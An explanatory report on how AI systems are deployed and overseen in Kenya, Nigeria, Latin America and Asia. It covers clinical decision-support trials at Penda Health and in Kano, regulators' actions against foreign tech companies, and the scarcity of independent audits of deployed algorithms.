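Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a hosted OpenAI model during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can overrule it.

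*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors then read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool.

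The published figures imply that, by the panel's standard, diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits when officers had the tool, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. Eight days later, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than two in five patients to ask this question. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the doctors on the panel, who agreed only moderately with one another about what counted as an error.

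A stronger trial followed between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Its lead author works for a Kenyan medical research programme, not for Penda or OpenAI. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group.

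After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because some clinics supplied more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the true effect probably lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Reviewers linked none of the 27 hospitalisations and six deaths to the tool. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

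Individual patients may still have benefited. A clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits in the trial also rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) emphasizes this improvement in its headline but also reports that patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly.

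### Better notes and better care in Kano

An experiment in Nigeria suggests why notes might improve more than patients' health. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 visits at two private clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, drafted a care plan, and revised it after reading an AI model's feedback. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and the feedback did not affect the treatment. The doctor later rated both versions of the plan, for most patients without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

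Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The AI's advice led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that did. It didn't help them find more real cases. A plan can read better because it is more complete and consistent, even if the health worker has missed the symptom that matters.

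The Kano result is a reason to be cautious about the error rates in Penda's first study, which also came from doctors reading notes. But the two settings differ, since Kano's health workers train mainly for community outreach and basic care and used a prototype tool.

The studies in both cities also tested human oversight. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In the Nairobi trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers fully followed only 19.5 percent of the alerts. The experts thought the officer's decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in just 28 percent of cases. Both places would have satisfied a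 law that only required a trained person to oversee the AI.

### Who supervised Penda's tool

Kenya's health ministry, its Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee all approved Penda's first study. Penda did the daily monitoring itself. Its managers could see the notes sent to the model and the alerts it produced, and its quality team investigated every report of possible patient harm. Before the rollout, the team had checked 100 responses from an earlier version and found none unsafe.

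Penda also counted visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, this happened in 35 to 40 percent of visits, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Managers then found the software was often too slow to help. They had it re-engineered, coached the officers and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest.

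In the first month, before most of this work, the tool had no statistically significant effect on diagnostic or treatment errors. Another clinic could rent the same model and do no better than Penda did that month. It might never find out if it lacked electronic records, which Penda had used since 2017, or staff to check the quality of care, which Penda already had. Officials who approved such a tool could ask the clinic every month for its rate of unresolved alerts, which would take less expertise than testing the model.

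### Regulators against foreign companies

A regulator with few staff can sometimes stop a foreign company quickly. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered people cryptocurrency if they let a metal sphere scan their eyes. The scan was meant to let them prove online that they were human and not an AI. Large crowds queued in Nairobi after the official launch in July 2023. The government suspended the scanning in early August, when Kenya's data commissioner had already told the company behind the project to stop collecting scan data. In May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, the High Court ruled that the collection had been unlawful and ordered the company to delete the data.

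Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator acted more slowly but imposed a heavier penalty. In July 2024, after an investigation of about three years, it fined Meta $220 million over WhatsApp's privacy policy, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Among its complaints was that Meta gave Nigerian users worse terms than people protected by European law. Sceptics of the Brussels effect would expect such a difference.

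In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. X then restricted the image tool, and both countries restored access within a month. Regulators in richer countries were also pressuring X, so the two blocks may not have caused the restriction.

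In all three cases the authorities knew which company to pursue and could see the conduct without testing a model. Crowds queued in public, WhatsApp published its privacy policy, and the images circulated on a social network. The Kampala lender's scores, by contrast, stay hidden. Nigeria and Indonesia are also large markets that a company would be reluctant to lose. The cases show that small authorities can act, but they are a biased sample because a regulator that never notices a harm doesn't make the news, so they can't be used to estimate how often authorities miss something.

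### Government systems in Argentina and India

A regulator may be reluctant to intervene when its own government uses an AI system. Buenos Aires used face recognition to look for fugitives, and the law allowed it to search only for people on an official list. Two civil society groups challenged the system, and a court ordered a technical examination. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the examination found officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. The judge's power to open the system's records was decisive, because the groups could not have proved the searches from outside.

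The Indian state of Telangana uses software called Samagra Vedika to match people's records across government databases, and the results can affect their access to welfare. Amnesty International tried to audit the software but could not get access to it. In 2024, Amnesty instead published its method and its findings on human rights.

Outsiders who can't see a system's software can sometimes study its results. The research group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural job guarantee, which depended on the national digital identity system. It documented delays and rejected payments by caste. The Kampala lender's loan records, by contrast, belong to a private company.

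### Two audits in Latin America

Eticas, an auditing organisation with a commercial arm and a nonprofit foundation, has audited several systems in Latin America. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the foundation, describe one that a government in the region uses to identify children who may need protection. The model uses 280 variables and a dataset covering 3.9 million children. Each month it suggests alerts for the 5 percent with the highest scores. The developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94 out of 1 for how well the model ranks children overall. At the threshold that triggers alerts, the model identified 73 percent of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

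Such separations are rare, affecting about 3 in 1,000 children. A rough calculation from these figures shows what this means for 100,000 children.

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 1 in 23 alerts is for a child whom the authorities later separate from the family, and the model misses more than a quarter of the children who are separated. A false alarm might do little harm if it leads to an offer of help, but a caseworker who trusts the 0.94 figure could wrongly dismiss concerns about a child who has no alert.

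The model also predicted the wrong outcome. Its developers chose separation because they could predict it best, although many abused children never enter the protection system. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and local incomes fell. Indigenous children got higher scores than others even though the developers had left ethnicity out of the data. Similarly, the Kampala lender could delete gender from its model and still refuse women, because phone sharing would partly indicate gender. The child-welfare model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included none.

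Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, which predicts when patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate, and published it in 2021. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's alarms were correct 68 percent of the time for men but only 39 percent for women, and it also missed a larger share of the women who deteriorated. These figures come from 2,874 records at a single hospital.

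### Why audits are so rare

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Under the strictest definition, they counted ten to fifteen. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, and usually can't tell which are still in use.

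The paper attributes the shortage more to a lack of funded demand than to a lack of skill. Eticas carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia with Germany's development agency, covering systems such as a landslide warning model in Rwanda and an agricultural chatbot in Kenya and India. The developers willingly shared code and data, and Eticas found fixable problems in every system. But a team that fixed them gained no certificate, contract or grant for doing so. About a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in development, an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year. According to the paper, none of them makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding.

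Eticas sells audits, so it would benefit if funders had to buy more. Its count may also have missed work in local languages. The assessors Dias interviewed put more weight on the shortage of trained people, and both explanations could be true. If every funder began requiring audits next year, much of the work would probably go to foreign firms, because Britain alone has 524 suppliers of AI assurance. Local firms would need time and contracts to catch up.

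A funder also has a stake in the audit's result, because it wants its project to look successful, much as the plants in Gujarat wanted a reading below the limit. The institutions that kept the child-welfare audit secret included the one that had paid for the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore recommend writing a publication requirement into the grant contract, before anyone knows what the audit will find.

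### Harm that stays at home

Private homes are even harder to examine than government offices. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) gives an illustrative example, which draws on fieldwork in Jordanian homes, of a domestic worker in Amman who may not know that a camera sends video of her to her employer's phone. Jordan has a data protection law and would look well prepared in a national assessment, but she knows of no office that would take her complaint. A domestic worker who complains may also lose her job. A separate interview study of 26 migrant domestic workers in China found that they could not in practice use the data protection law that covered them.

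### Downloaded models and personal accounts

Regulators know least about AI that people use without a contract or a licence. Adams and colleagues report that 53 percent of the world's population has used generative AI tools, but this figure doesn't distinguish between using a hospital's approved system and a nurse using AI on their own phone. Abaluck and colleagues designed their Kano tool to resemble how health workers already informally consult AI models. Figures for downloaded models are even harder to obtain, because a count of downloads can't show how many copies people later made or whether anyone used them to make decisions about loans or patients.

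The agent tests give some reason for concern about these models. The open-weight model passed half as many tasks as the closed one, but the comparison involved only one model of each kind, and the closed one was also larger. South Korea's institute also compared larger and smaller versions of two open-weight models. The larger versions generally passed more often, with one exception in the fraud tests, and a lender with a single cheap computer can run only a small model.

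Downloadable models also have benefits that a ban would remove. A team in Uganda can adapt one to Luganda without waiting for a foreign company to do it, and can keep using the version it has tested. Lelapa AI, a South African company, has built InkubaLM, a small model for African languages. Galdon Clavell and Magaard favour such local models because they make countries less dependent on a few foreign suppliers.

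Indonesia could block Grok by ordering internet providers to cut off one service, but that would not work against an image model that thousands of people had already saved on their laptops. The authorities would have to pursue the people who misused the model or the websites that spread the images. They could at least hold a licensed clinic or lender responsible for whatever software its staff used, if they could find out about it.
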